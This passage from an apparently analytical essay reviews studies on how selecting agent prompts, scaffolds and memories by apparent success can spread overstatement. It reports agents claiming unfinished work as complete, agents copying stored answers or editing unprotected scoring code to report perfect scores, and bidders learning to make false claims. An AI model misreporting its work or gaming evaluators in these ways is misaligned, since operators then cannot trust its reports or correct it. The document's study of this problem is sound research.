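Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, and h is the share of the variance in those scores that comes from real differences. κ is the expected value of the largest of K random draws, in standard deviations: about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates and shrinks when the scores are less noisy or the candidates really differ. In the example of ten equal configurations, h is 0, σ is about 11 points and κ is about 1.54, which gives an overestimate of 17 points, close to the exact figure of 16.

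Hu and Tang tested the effect by having Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, classifying banking queries and solving school mathematics problems. In each of 20 rounds, the model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a selection set. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 tasks not used for selection. The final score on the selection set exceeded accuracy on those 600 tasks by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 tasks, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

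Retention can produce apparent progress without real improvement. In one experiment, Hu and Tang started from an instruction that already worked well. Over the first four runs with 16 selection tasks, measured gains averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points on two kinds of task, while accuracy on the 600 other tasks changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

Existing optimizers have the same problem. GEPA, for example, is a program that improves prompts by having a model reflect on failures. On the banking queries, with 16 validation tasks, it measured a gain of 18.8 points when the real gain was 1.2.

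Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimated how large a gain luck alone would produce. The program SkillOpt tried 20 versions of a mathematics skill on 50 problems and found an improvement of 6.0 points. In simulations where no version was really better, the best of 20 typically appeared 6.2 points better. SkillOpt's improvement on new problems was 0.4 points. GEPA also found an improvement of 6.0 points in mathematics, but it compared only three candidates on 100 problems, and luck alone would rarely produce more than 4.9 points in that setting. Its accuracy on new problems rose from 85.2% to 90.8%.

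A gain of the same size can therefore be luck in one search and real in another, depending on how many candidates the program tried and how many tasks it tried them on. Giummarra and colleagues offer their estimate as a diagnostic, not a rule for accepting changes. In another of their runs, a skill's score rose from 0.620 to 0.776 on the selection tasks but fell by 3.2 points on new ones.

The effect is just as clear for whole scaffolds. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared three automated methods of designing scaffolds for competition mathematics. Each method chose a scaffold by its score on one competition's 2024 problems, and accuracy then dropped by more than 10% on the 2025 problems. A hand-designed scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer dropped by only about 5%, which suggests that harder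 problems explain only part of the larger drop. The chosen scaffolds also fell below their original scores when the researchers scored them ten more times on the 2024 problems. Gideoni and colleagues recommend reporting final results on a test set of at least 300 questions, counting repetitions, and suggest retesting the top fifth of candidates during a search.

All of these studies scored answers by fixed rules, so no agent's account of its work could inflate the results. When a chosen configuration disappoints in practice, an operator can't tell from that alone whether luck or misrepresentation inflated its score. Scoring it on fresh tasks with the same measure removes the effect of luck, but only verifying the outcomes also removes the effect of misrepresentation. Suppose a configuration's apparent success rate was 80% during selection and 72% on fresh tasks, and verification shows that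 it completed 60% of the fresh tasks. About 8 points of the original figure came from luck, and 12 came from failures that were counted as successes.

Luck and misrepresentation also differ in what copies inherit. A lucky score gives a copy no advantage on new tasks, while a tendency to report failures as successes may keep helping it. But a lucky score can still affect selection if the operator keeps comparing challengers with it. Hu and Tang suggest that an instruction chosen partly by luck may block later improvements, because a challenger must beat a score that the instruction would not achieve again. Their experiments do not isolate this effect.

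### Whether stricter selection favors exaggeration

Employers who rank job applicants by personality questionnaires also select on self-description. *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions* (Rosse, Stecher and colleagues, 1998) compared 197 applicants with 73 current employees of a property management firm at a Colorado ski resort. Applicants completed the questionnaire as part of applying, while employees knew that their managers would not see the results. The applicants distorted their answers significantly more, and the amount of distortion varied considerably among them. Rosse and colleagues conclude that this distortion can significantly affect who gets hired.

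They also expected exaggeration to matter more when an employer hires a smaller fraction of applicants, as earlier simulations had suggested. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose 5% of applicants exaggerate, their true qualities are the same as everyone else's on average, and exaggeration raises their scores by one standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the exaggerators' share of those hired is:

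| Who gets hired | Exaggerators among them |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 5% |
| Top half | 8% |
| Top 10% | 18% |
| Top 1% | 36% |

With half as much exaggeration, exaggerators would make up about 15% of the top 1%, so most of the people hired would not be exaggerators. This smaller figure may be more realistic, because a meta-analysis that Rosse and colleagues cite found that deliberate faking raised scores by nearly half a standard deviation.

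A questionnaire can remain useful on average even when its highest scores are misleading. In a later set of meta-analyses covering 80 paired samples, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues found that personality scores kept 64–72% of their power to predict outcomes such as job performance when people had a motive to fake. But as Rosse and colleagues point out, a correlation across all applicants barely changes when the order changes among the top few, who are the people an employer hires. Likewise, apparent and verified success could be closely related across all configurations even if the best-looking configuration is not the best.

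The comparison with hiring has limits. An employer usually can't verify a statement such as "I am a productive person", but an agent's report concerns particular tasks that someone could check. An agent's apparent success also can't exceed 100%, so the steep rise at the top of a normal distribution does not apply directly.

For agents, the effect of stricter selection depends on whether apparent success varies more because of differences in ability or in overstatement. To a first approximation, ability contributes (1 − r̄) times the standard deviation of p, and overstatement contributes (1 − p̄) times the standard deviation of r. For the 12 models on OverclaimBench, ability contributes about 2.7 points and overstatement about 7.8. An operator who kept only the model whose reviews most often looked complete would therefore be selecting mainly for misleading reports. If all the models had disclosed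 incomplete reviews at the same rate, the same rule would have picked the most thorough one.

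## Whether configurations differ in overstatement and pass it on

Selection can raise the average false-success rate, r, only if r differs among the configurations an operator chooses between and copies keep the difference. There is good evidence that r differs, and some of the differences come from parts an operator can change while keeping the same model. The evidence that copies inherit these differences is weaker. Stored histories pass on habits of checking, but direct measurements of r in both a configuration and its copies are lacking.

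### Scaffolds that never record a failure

The clearest difference between scaffolds comes from the status field that AppWorld agents fill in themselves. Advani counted the entries under four scaffolds:

| Scaffold | Runs | "Success" | "Fail" | No entry | "Success" among entries | "Success" among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| react | 2,340 | 1,503 | 0 | 837 | 100% | 64% |
| plan_exec | 2,340 | 1,099 | 0 | 1,241 | 100% | 47% |
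| full_code_refl | 2,340 | 1,224 | 293 | 823 | 81% | 52% |
| ipfuncall | 1,170 | 790 | 161 | 219 | 83% | 68% |

No model recorded a failure under the first two scaffolds, but models from the same families did under the other two, so the scaffold made the difference. Advani does not explain how, though scaffold instructions that mention only how to mark a task complete could have this effect.

Ranking the scaffolds by this field and ignoring missing entries puts the first pair (100%) ahead of the second (81–83%). Counting missing entries as failures puts ipfuncall first and plan_exec last. Neither ranking is a good guide to ability, since only about 30% of the successes recorded under ipfuncall and full_code_refl were real. Advani gives no verified success rates for the first pair, so it is unclear which scaffold an operator should have kept.

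### How much depends on the model

An operator who edits only prompts and scaffolds can't change whatever part of r comes from the model. OverclaimBench, the set of file-review tasks, gives a rough idea of how large that part is, because seven of the models ran in the same scaffold, Claude Code. In incomplete reviews, the share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a spread of 26 percentage points.

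Even this comparison does not hold the scaffold perfectly constant. Smyth and colleagues cite a user's bug report that one version of Claude Code included an instruction, for Opus 5 only, not to use subagents unless the user asked. A vendor can therefore change part of a configuration without the operator seeing it.

The same benchmark shows that an instruction can matter about as much as the model. When Smyth and colleagues required the models to delegate to subagents, at least 83% of the incomplete reviews from each of the six models were misleading. For Opus 5, that is at least 24 percentage points more than when it could choose whether to delegate. The comparison is imperfect because delegation also led to more complete reviews, so the reviews that remained incomplete may have differed from those left incomplete when delegation was optional. The instruction only concerned how to divide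 the work, so an operator who added it would have no reason to expect less honest reports. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", which may be one cause.

Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models within the Claude or GPT family were less likely to mislead about an incomplete review. An operator who switches to a vendor's stronger model may therefore get more work done without lowering r.

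### Tools, division of work and stopping rules

A model may also report differently when the scaffold gives it different tools. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested this with scripted two-step tasks, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants. The agent had to end certain replies with a tag showing how far the task had progressed. The researchers compared two conditions at the point where the agent had finished only the first step. In one, it still had the tool for the second step. In the other, the researchers removed the tool and added a note that another system would handle the step.

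The task was equally unfinished in both conditions, but the share of responses that reported it as completed rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployed models, with increases of 9.2 to 87.6 points for individual models. Part of the increase came from agents that had previously left out the tag, since the share of responses with a tag rose from 31% to 76%. The tags also became less accurate. About 20% of them were false reports of completion in the first condition, compared with 85% in the second.

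The agents may have taken "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do, which would make the tag a reasonable description of their own part. But an operator who counts completed tasks would still be counting an unfinished one. A follow-up experiment with eight of the models tested the two changes separately, and each raised false completion. Scaffolds that split a task among several agents routinely create this situation, so two scaffolds can differ in r while using the same model.

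The scaffold also determines what ends a run. Wang and colleagues surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks (software kits for building scaffolds) and found that 13 normally end a run when the model produces a signal, such as a reply that requests no further action. In OpenHands, a coding-agent program they examined separately, a reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to "finished", which the code defines as having completed the task. The program has another status for agents that are stuck, but an agent that stops partway through and writes a message still gets "finished". An operator who counts finished runs would credit that agent with a success even if the agent wrote that it had failed.

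Some differences appear only with particular combinations of model and instruction. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave the same 278-word file of coding rules to four agents and compared their work with and without it. One rule required a key on any request that might be sent twice, so that repeating the request would have no further effect. Another required agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous.

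OpenAI's Codex CLI applied the key requirement to parts of the program where the task had not asked for it. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported the work complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. It never did so on the same tasks without the file, and the other three agents never did so with or without it. The 11 steps came from four projects, because later steps inherited an earlier step's mistake. Codex CLI's own tests had passed, and its reading of the rules was defensible.

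The instruction file widened the gap between apparent and verified success mainly by causing failures. Codex CLI passed 99% of the hidden tests without the file, so it had almost no failures to misreport. The experiment therefore can't show whether the file changed r, but it does show that an instruction file that worked well with one model may give a different result with another.

Ability also varies with the scaffold, which can offset differences in r. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 32% of 77 tasks under the Codex scaffold, 22% under Goose, 21% under Pi and 13% under Qwen Code. The benchmark did not measure reporting, but if agents under Codex reported 20% of their failures as successes, Goose would match Codex's reported success rate with an r of 31%, and Qwen Code would match it with an r of 38%. These differences in r are small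 compared with those on OverclaimBench, so a scaffold that completes less than half as many tasks could still come out ahead in a comparison based on reports.

These results support the premise that r varies among configurations that share a model. They don't show how much r varies among the configurations that ordinary operators compare, which may differ by only a line or two. The AppWorld scaffolds differ in basic design, and the scripted experiment made an unusually large change to the agent's situation.

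### What copies carry

A copy inherits overstatement only if the operator copies the part that causes it. Operators copy configurations in several ways, and each carries something different:

| What the operator copies | What it can carry | What can interrupt the inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Rules about how to work and report | A model that reads or follows the rules differently |
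| Skill file | A procedure, with or without a step that checks the result | An edit, or a scaffold that does not load the skill |
| Stored history or memory | Earlier actions and habits of checking | Clearing the memory or condensing it into notes |
| Forked scaffold (a modified copy of its code) | Tools, stopping rules and status fields | A redesign of the program |

Forking a scaffold is probably the most reliable way to pass on overstatement. If the program labels every run that ends quietly "finished", its copies will do the same until someone rewrites that code. Text passes on overstatement less reliably because its effect depends on the model, as Dhuri's experiment showed.

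The best evidence on whether overstatement is inherited concerns stored histories. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models use simulated calendar, task and mail services. An agent first completed one task. The researchers then changed a detail of the service, such as renaming the participants field from "attendees" to "guests", and gave the agent a similar task. The service still accepted requests in the old form but ignored the outdated field, so an agent could schedule a meeting with no participants and receive a normal confirmation.

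Agents with experience of the old version usually repeated their earlier request. When the documentation was complete, they succeeded in 26–49% of tasks, depending on the kind of change, while agents with no experience succeeded in 88–100%. In 347 of the 348 failed runs, the experienced agent told the user the task was done, so r was almost 100% for this kind of failure.

Xu and colleagues then varied the history that the agent received. In some runs, it was the agent's own earlier task. In others, the researchers wrote the earlier task, with or without a step that read back the stored result to confirm it.

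| Earlier task in the history | Agents that read back their next result | Success on the next task |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers, with a read-back step | 84% | 88% |
| Done by the agent itself | 30% | 46% |
| Written by the researchers, without the step | 17% | 58% |

The two written histories give the cleaner comparison, since they differ mainly in the read-back step. Including that step raised the read-back rate by 67 points and the success rate by 30. Agents evidently copied the procedure along with the request. Reading back doesn't fully explain the differences in success, however, because agents with their own history read back more often than agents with the shorter written history but succeeded less often.

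A stored history can therefore pass on carefulness or its absence. The argument needs configurations to pass on a tendency to overstate success, which this result does not quite show. The read-back step changed how often agents failed, while the share of failures they reported as successes was already close to its maximum. If agents misreported failures at the same rate in these runs, the gap between reported and verified success would have been about 12 points with the read-back step and 42 points without it, almost entirely because verified success differed.

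Notes passed on the old usage less strongly than complete conversations did. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with tasks that the agent could not do without its memory. Outdated experience lowered success by 53 points when the agent had the whole conversation and by 20–30 points when it had a memory file, retrieved notes or a skill. The outdated detail still appeared in 60–73% of the memory files and 92% of the notes that came with skills. More experience made agents less careful. When they had the whole conversation, success fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

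False reports can also persist when the context stays the same. In a follow-up test, Wang, Wang and Wu asked six models again about unfinished tasks that the models had already reported as completed. The models reported completion again in all 820 cases. Deleting the earlier false tag corrected at most 0.6% of answers, so evidently something in the rest of the context, and not just the earlier answer, led the models to repeat the false report. A copy that includes that context would probably produce the same false report, at least with the same model.

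### Deliberate design as an objection

Operators use judgment when they keep or change a configuration. They read instruction files, guess why something went wrong and rewrite the text. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) make this point about AI development in general. They are responding to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection and so favor selfish ones.

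Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. But they argue that a process can meet these conditions and still resemble biological evolution only slightly. Developers borrow improvements from one another, so lines of descent become tangled. They also replace whole designs instead of accumulating small changes. Most importantly, they can partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to domestication, and Boudry, in *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs*, gives the example of dogs that people bred to be friendly and obedient.

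Their subject is selfishness and the pursuit of power, but the objection applies at least as well to overstatement. Selection by apparent success can be slow. In the earlier example with two equally common configurations, one round of retention raised average r by only 0.7 points. An operator who notices a misleading summary can add a rule requiring the agent to list everything it did not finish. If the rule works, one edit could undo many rounds of selection. The operator can also copy the rule into every configuration at once, including those that would never have acquired it by chance.

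Breeders can select only for what they observe. A breeder who wants dogs that are gentle at home but sees them only in a show ring will select for gentleness in the ring. Similarly, an operator who wants finished work but sees only reports will select configurations that report finished work, even if they make each edit deliberately.

The operator may even remove a rule that improves honesty. Suppose a configuration completes 50 of 100 tasks and reports 25 of its 50 failures as successes, so it appears to complete 75. The operator adds a rule requiring it to list unfinished work, and it then reports only 10 failures as successes. It still completes 50 tasks, but its apparent total falls to 60. An operator who judges edits by apparent success will conclude that the rule did harm and delete it.

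Selecting by reported success can also undervalue a rule that improves the work. When Xu and colleagues told agents to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch, success with outdated experience rose from 46% to 91% when the documentation was complete. But agents without the instruction had reported nearly all their failures as successes, so an operator relying on agents' reports would have seen hardly any improvement. The operator would still have seen that agents with the instruction made more than twice as many calls to the model as agents whose experience was still valid.

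Writing a rule also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In another condition, Xu and colleagues put an instruction to consult the documentation in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any request. Agents followed it in 98% of the first tasks but only 4% of the later ones, and success fell to 29%. When the same instruction came with the later request, every agent followed it and success rose to 99%. An operator who sees an agent obey a standing rule once might wrongly assume that it will keep doing so.

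The objection holds when operators require the same reporting rule in every configuration and keep it even if apparent success falls. If the rule works equally well everywhere, no configuration gains an advantage by lacking it. The objection also holds when operators verify outcomes, because deliberate edits and selection then both favor finished work. It partly holds when operators rebuild configurations from scratch so often that small advantages never accumulate.

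It is weakest when a program proposes changes and keeps whichever version scores best, because no one may read the edits and the program selects only on the score. Boudry and Friederich themselves agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they reproduced and competed without human supervision. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry also accepts that Darwinian selection works in software as well as in living things. Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks about whether people will control the process, and operators who see only apparent success control it less than they think.

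### What would defeat the two premises

If the model alone determined r, selection for overstatement could act only through the choice of model, and the argument would fail for prompts and scaffolds. The AppWorld scaffolds and the delegation experiment are evidence against this as a general claim, but it remains plausible that the small edits operators usually make hardly affect r. On Dhuri's main set of tasks, with or without the rules file, three of the four agents never reported completion on a task where they had failed most of the hidden tests. However, they failed too rarely for this to be a good test of the claim.

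The argument would also fail if copies lost their reporting habits quickly enough. Suppose two kinds of configuration each complete half their tasks. The first reports 20% of its failures as successes, so it appears to succeed 60% of the time. The second reports 50% of its failures as successes and appears to succeed 75% of the time. If operators copy configurations in proportion to apparent success, each configuration of the second kind leaves 1.25 times as many copies as one of the first. The second kind can spread from small numbers only if more than 80% (1/1.25) of its copies keep the habit in each round. If 10% of its copies lose the habit in each round and become like the first kind, it will level off at half the population. Under a steeper rule, such as copying only the configurations with the highest apparent success, the habit could persist even if more copies lost it.

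The rate of loss for real configurations is unknown. It may be low for skills, since most copies in Seddik's data did not pick up later edits to their source. Many instruction files also change little after creation. But vendors keep replacing the models that use this text, so its effect may change even when the text does not.

Wang, Wang and Wu found that reporting behavior changed between GPT models given the same reporting instruction on customer-service tasks in telecom. GPT-4.1 correctly reported the stage of the work in only 6% of its messages while a task was under way, but in 89% once the task was complete. For GPT-6 Astra, after the researchers removed a formatting wrapper from its replies, the figures were 100% and 48%. The newer model reported accurately during the work but often did not say that it had finished. An operator who upgraded the model and kept the same instruction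 file would therefore get different reporting behavior.

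## What has happened in systems that select on scores or verdicts

Automated systems that keep whatever appears to work often store failed work as successes, and their scores can rise while real results stay flat or get worse. Selection has also produced real improvement, mainly where a program tested the finished code by running it. The evidence comes from agents that save memories, programs that search for better prompts and scaffolds, and a simulated contest between bidders. None of it measures r, the share of failures that pass as successes, over repeated rounds of retention.

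### Memories saved on an AI judge's verdict

Some web agents save lessons from one task and use them on later ones. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, tested three ways of doing this on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. ReasoningBank writes short lessons from every run and labels each as coming from a success or a failure. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) writes a reusable procedure only when a run appears to have succeeded. Agent Skill Induction (ASI) writes small programs and stores those that pass a trial run.

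In all three methods, an AI judge decides what counts as a success. The judge receives the agent's reasoning and final answer, and in some versions the final state of the browser, but not the pages the agent visited on the way. Because the verdict rests largely on the agent's own account, these methods are the closest match to an operator who relies on apparent success.

Hajimiri and colleagues compared ReasoningBank's labels with WebArena's own check of each outcome. On shopping tasks, when the agent used Gemini 3 Flash, 52.9% of the runs labeled as successes had failed. With GPT-5.4-mini, 59.5% had. The other columns below follow from the published counts. As before, m is the share of real successes that look like failures.

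| Model and site | Failed, among runs labeled successes | r | m | Apparent success (s) | Verified success (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, shopping | 52.9% | 48% | 45% | 51% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, forum | 30.2% | 15% | 46% | 30% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, store administration | 42.6% | 39% | 44% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, shopping | 59.5% | 29% | 45% | 36% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, forum | 60.0% | 14% | 65% | 19% | 22% |
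| GPT-5.4-mini, store administration | 48.1% | 25% | 48% | 34% | 34% |

On Gemini's shopping runs, the judge accepted 48% of the failures and 55% of the successes, which is little better than chance. In store administration, its errors in the two directions almost canceled, so apparent and verified success rates differed by about one point or less. An operator who compared only those averages would think the judge accurate and might keep the runs it labeled successes, more than 40% of which were failures.

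ReasoningBank keeps lessons from failures too, so a false verdict changes only how it presents a lesson. AWM writes a procedure only when the judge rules the run a success. With Gemini 3 Flash on shopping tasks, 59% of AWM's runs failed and 49.5% of its procedures came from failed runs, so the judge filtered out few of the failures. The judge did much better on the forum, where 53% of runs failed but only 10.9% of procedures came from them. With GPT-5.4-mini, failed runs produced 52.3% of the procedures for shopping and 19.1% for the forum. In store administration, they produced about 42% with either model.

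ASI has a different fault. It counts a trial run as a success if the agent completes the task, even when the new program fails immediately and the agent finishes without it. With GPT-5.4-mini on shopping tasks, 72% of the new programs failed at their first use, and the judge still passed more than half of those trials. As a result, about 39% of all the programs tried on those tasks entered the library despite failing. One stored program for requesting refunds always gave the reason as "It broke after just three days of use", whatever the real reason was.

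The effect of these false successes on later work is unclear. AWM and ASI can be compared fairly with a plain agent that has no memory, because all three share code and prompts and have the same limit of ten steps. With Gemini 3 Flash, AWM scored 4.6 percentage points below the plain agent on shopping tasks and 1.3 points below it in store administration, but 2.2 points above it on the forum, where its procedures were cleanest. ASI scored 4.0 points above the plain agent in store administration, where it accepted the fewest faulty programs, and slightly below it on the other two sites.

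ReasoningBank does not fit this pattern. It matched the plain agent on shopping and store administration tasks but scored 5.4 points lower on forum tasks, where it had the smallest share of false successes. It uses different prompts and settings, so the comparison is only approximate. Most of these differences are only a few points, and scores commonly varied by one or two points between repeated runs. A direct test would be to remove the false successes from a memory and rerun the same tasks.

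Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, came closer to such a test by controlling what went into a skill. They collected successful and failed runs, had a model condense five at a time into a skill file, and varied how many of the five had succeeded. They tested the skills with two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, on three benchmarks. Compared with having no skill, skills made from five successes raised the success rate by 11 to 29 points, while skills made from five failures lowered it by 2 to 11 points. Skills made from one success and four failures still raised it in all six comparisons, though in one by less than a point.

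The model that wrote those skills was given labels showing which runs had succeeded. Jiang and colleagues also tested withholding the labels, which made little difference when all five runs were successes but much more when some were failures. For Gemini CLI on one set of command-line tasks, skills written from three successes and two failures gave a success rate of 74.6% with the labels and 40.0% without them, compared with 50.0% with no skill. A memory that relies on a poor judge will have some false labels. Jiang and colleagues did not test false labels, which could do more harm than missing ones.

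Both studies measure whether agents complete later tasks, not how they report them. A memory full of failures recorded as successes could widen the gap just by making agents fail more often. It could also raise r if later agents learn from it to write the kind of report that persuades the judge. The label errors that Hajimiri and colleagues published are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether false successes became more common as the memory filled up.

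### Prompts that score better without working better

In prompt optimization, versions of a configuration compete directly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running automated prompt optimization for contract analysis, legal compliance and code-quality review. A model proposes a change to a prompt, and the system reruns the test cases and keeps the change if the pass rate does not fall. AI judges do much of the scoring.

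One of these cases closely resembles selection for misrepresentation. A judge compared the agent's explanations of contract defects with reference explanations and gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at identifying defects.

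Some of that 57-point rise may not be overstatement. Wahi describes a judge of the same kind rejecting a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. Some of the explanations that passed after the change may therefore have been correct all along, in which case the new wording lowered m as well as raising r. Separating the two effects would require an independent check of the explanations.

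In another case, the system selected a prompt that did not work. Wahi was trying to bring an AI judge's ratings of code closer to human ratings on a five-point scale. One proposed change replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the scoring program filled in a 3 for every missing value. The original judge had tended to give 4s and 5s, so a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system promoted the broken prompt, and a person later found it.

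In that case, the candidate won through a flaw in the scoring program, and no agent misreported its work. The optimizer did not need to understand the flaw to select that candidate. Selection can favor any error that makes a configuration look better, including a persuasive false report.

Selection can also remove good behavior. A fault in importing human decisions had marked some non-compliant contracts as compliant. When the agent correctly pointed out missing tax clauses in such a contract, the judge counted this as a mistake. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which improved the score but made the agent worse at the job.

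The largest discrepancy Wahi reports came from inflated measurement rather than selection. Some agents had access to stored results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. In a contract-analysis test, agents with this access passed all 47 cases, while agents using the same skill without it passed 68.1%. Across six sets of tests, runs with access always scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. Wahi does not report this inflation growing from round to round, but it would have made selection by those scores useless.

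These failures were not the usual outcome. Over about 50 rounds of optimization, Wahi's automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. An AI reviewer had approved six of them, which then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. On the largest set of tests, with 100 contract cases, one optimization run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for selection and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back. The similar gains suggest that the prompt was not simply fitted to the selection cases. But an AI judge scored both groups, so a prompt tuned to score well with that judge would also do well on both.

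Wahi's account is a field report based on one family of models, and most of its test sets have fewer than 20 cases. Wahi recorded failures that came up during other work, so their number isn't an estimate of how often such failures occur elsewhere.

### Scaffold searches that run the code

A program that searches for better scaffolds can score each candidate by running the code it produces, so persuasive wording has less influence on the score. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) does this for secure programming. A model proposes changes to a scaffold's prompts, tools and control logic. Each candidate then writes code for a set of tasks, and the search scores it on whether the code works and whether it withstands a known attack.

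Yu and colleagues compared their system with two earlier ones, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Meta-Harness. Each system searched on 30 tasks from the SecRepoBench benchmark and then attempted 60 new ones, half with familiar types of bug and half with unfamiliar types. The starting scaffold produced working, secure code on 46.7% of the search tasks, 50.0% of the new tasks with familiar bug types and 36.7% of those with unfamiliar types. The table gives the change from those figures in percentage points.

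| Search system | Search tasks | New tasks, familiar bugs | New tasks, unfamiliar bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | +13.3 | +3.3 | −3.4 |
| Meta-Harness, selecting for working code only | +10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Meta-Harness, selecting for working and secure code | +6.6 | +6.7 | +6.6 |
| Harmony Harness | +30.0 | +36.7 | +30.0 |

One task is worth about 3.3 points, so small differences mean little. Still, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the first version of Meta-Harness lost most or all of their improvement on new tasks, even when the types of bug were familiar, while Harmony Harness kept all of its improvement. Selecting by score can therefore produce gains that carry over to new tasks, at least when the score comes from running the code. On security alone, Harmony Harness kept about 55% of its gain on unfamiliar bugs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept none.

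When Yu and colleagues inspected the Darwin Gödel Machine's candidates, they repeatedly found scaffolds that assumed every task contained the bugs common in the search tasks. The coding agents in AgentSWE had similarly fitted their work to the examples they could see. A scaffold fitted this way solves the tasks it is scored on, so its poor results on new tasks do not mean that failures were counted as successes.

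A different variant of Yu and colleagues' search overstated its success on the search tasks themselves. In this variant, the model that proposed changes could read the scoring program's raw error messages, and the search accepted any change that did not reduce the share of working code. The search reported that all 30 tasks ended in working, secure code. Yu and colleagues inspected the runs, found that the code was not secure, and called the perfect score an artifact. The search could not edit the scoring files, so protecting them was not enough to prevent the false score. The finding rests on inspection, so it does not give a value for r.

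Yu and colleagues also followed one version of their search over three generations and tested the best scaffold from each on the 60 new tasks. The starting scaffold succeeded on 43.3%, and the three selected scaffolds on 50.0%, 58.3% and 56.7%. The final drop is only about one task. This is some of the best evidence that repeated selection can raise verified success. By contrast, a scaffold that had won an earlier search without feedback from running the code succeeded on 35.0% of the new tasks, worse than the scaffold the search had started from.

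Results are much worse when a candidate can affect its own score. Yu and colleagues deliberately removed the protection around their scoring program, and the agent changed the program and reported 100% on every measure. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports less extreme results with AEvo, a system in which one model revises the way another searches for solutions. The task was to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. With a protected evaluator, AEvo completed 100 rounds without cheating and reached 1,138 cycles. Without that protection, one of three runs reached a valid 1,167 cycles, and the other two exploited the evaluation and produced no valid result.

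Those three runs are a small sample. The unprotected version also lacked the organized record of earlier attempts, so the missing protection may not explain the whole difference.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers had a closely related problem when they tried to reduce invented tool use, in which an agent reports running a tool that it never ran. One variant scored well on their test for this behavior without fixing it. The case is especially relevant because the trait under selection was a kind of false report. However, it is a single variant, so it is not evidence about the average across a population.

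### Bidders who compete through their claims

All the systems above had some check on the work, however poor. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a setting where selection involved no check. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two AI agents compete for a contract. Each bidder has a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and limits, and its only goal is to win. The client, played by GPT-4o, reads what the bidders say and chooses one. An auditor, also GPT-4o, sees the private profiles and counts the false claims afterwards, but does not influence the choice.

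After a session, a bidder reviews what happened and rewrites its instructions. Ying and colleagues tested six models before and after one such revision, with prompts that permitted deception and with prompts that did not mention it. In the best-known result, Qwen's win rate rose from 0.12 to 0.56 when deception was permitted. The profiles stayed the same, so the increase did not come from greater capability.

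Averages over the six models show how the amount of deception changed:

| Bidders | Win rate | Turns with a false claim | False claims per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception not mentioned, before revision | 6% | 48% | 3.3 |
| Deception permitted, before revision | 7% | 67% | 3.6 |
| Deception not mentioned, after revision | 37% | 63% | 3.7 |
| Deception permitted, after revision | 41% | 76% | 3.8 |

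The share of turns with a false claim rose for every model under both kinds of prompt. Of the studies in this section, this one most directly measures overstatement rising after agents learn what wins.

But the increase in false claims does not explain the increase in wins. Before any revision, permission to deceive raised the share of turns with a false claim from 48% to 67% but barely changed the win rate. Bidders that revised their instructions without such permission made about as many false claims but won five times as often. They must have learned something else, such as which claims the client cared about or how to present them. Qwen, which gained the most with permission, made slightly fewer false claims per session after revising (3.82, down from 3.88), although it spread them over more of its turns.

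Ying and colleagues also told some bidders to revise toward honesty and others toward deception. Honesty-guided bidders could also win, and Gemini won every contract under that guidance. But honesty-guided Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with roughly 3.7 for bidders that revised without guidance. A smaller share of the honesty-guided bidders' turns contained a false claim. The experiment therefore compares styles of deception more than it compares honesty with deception.

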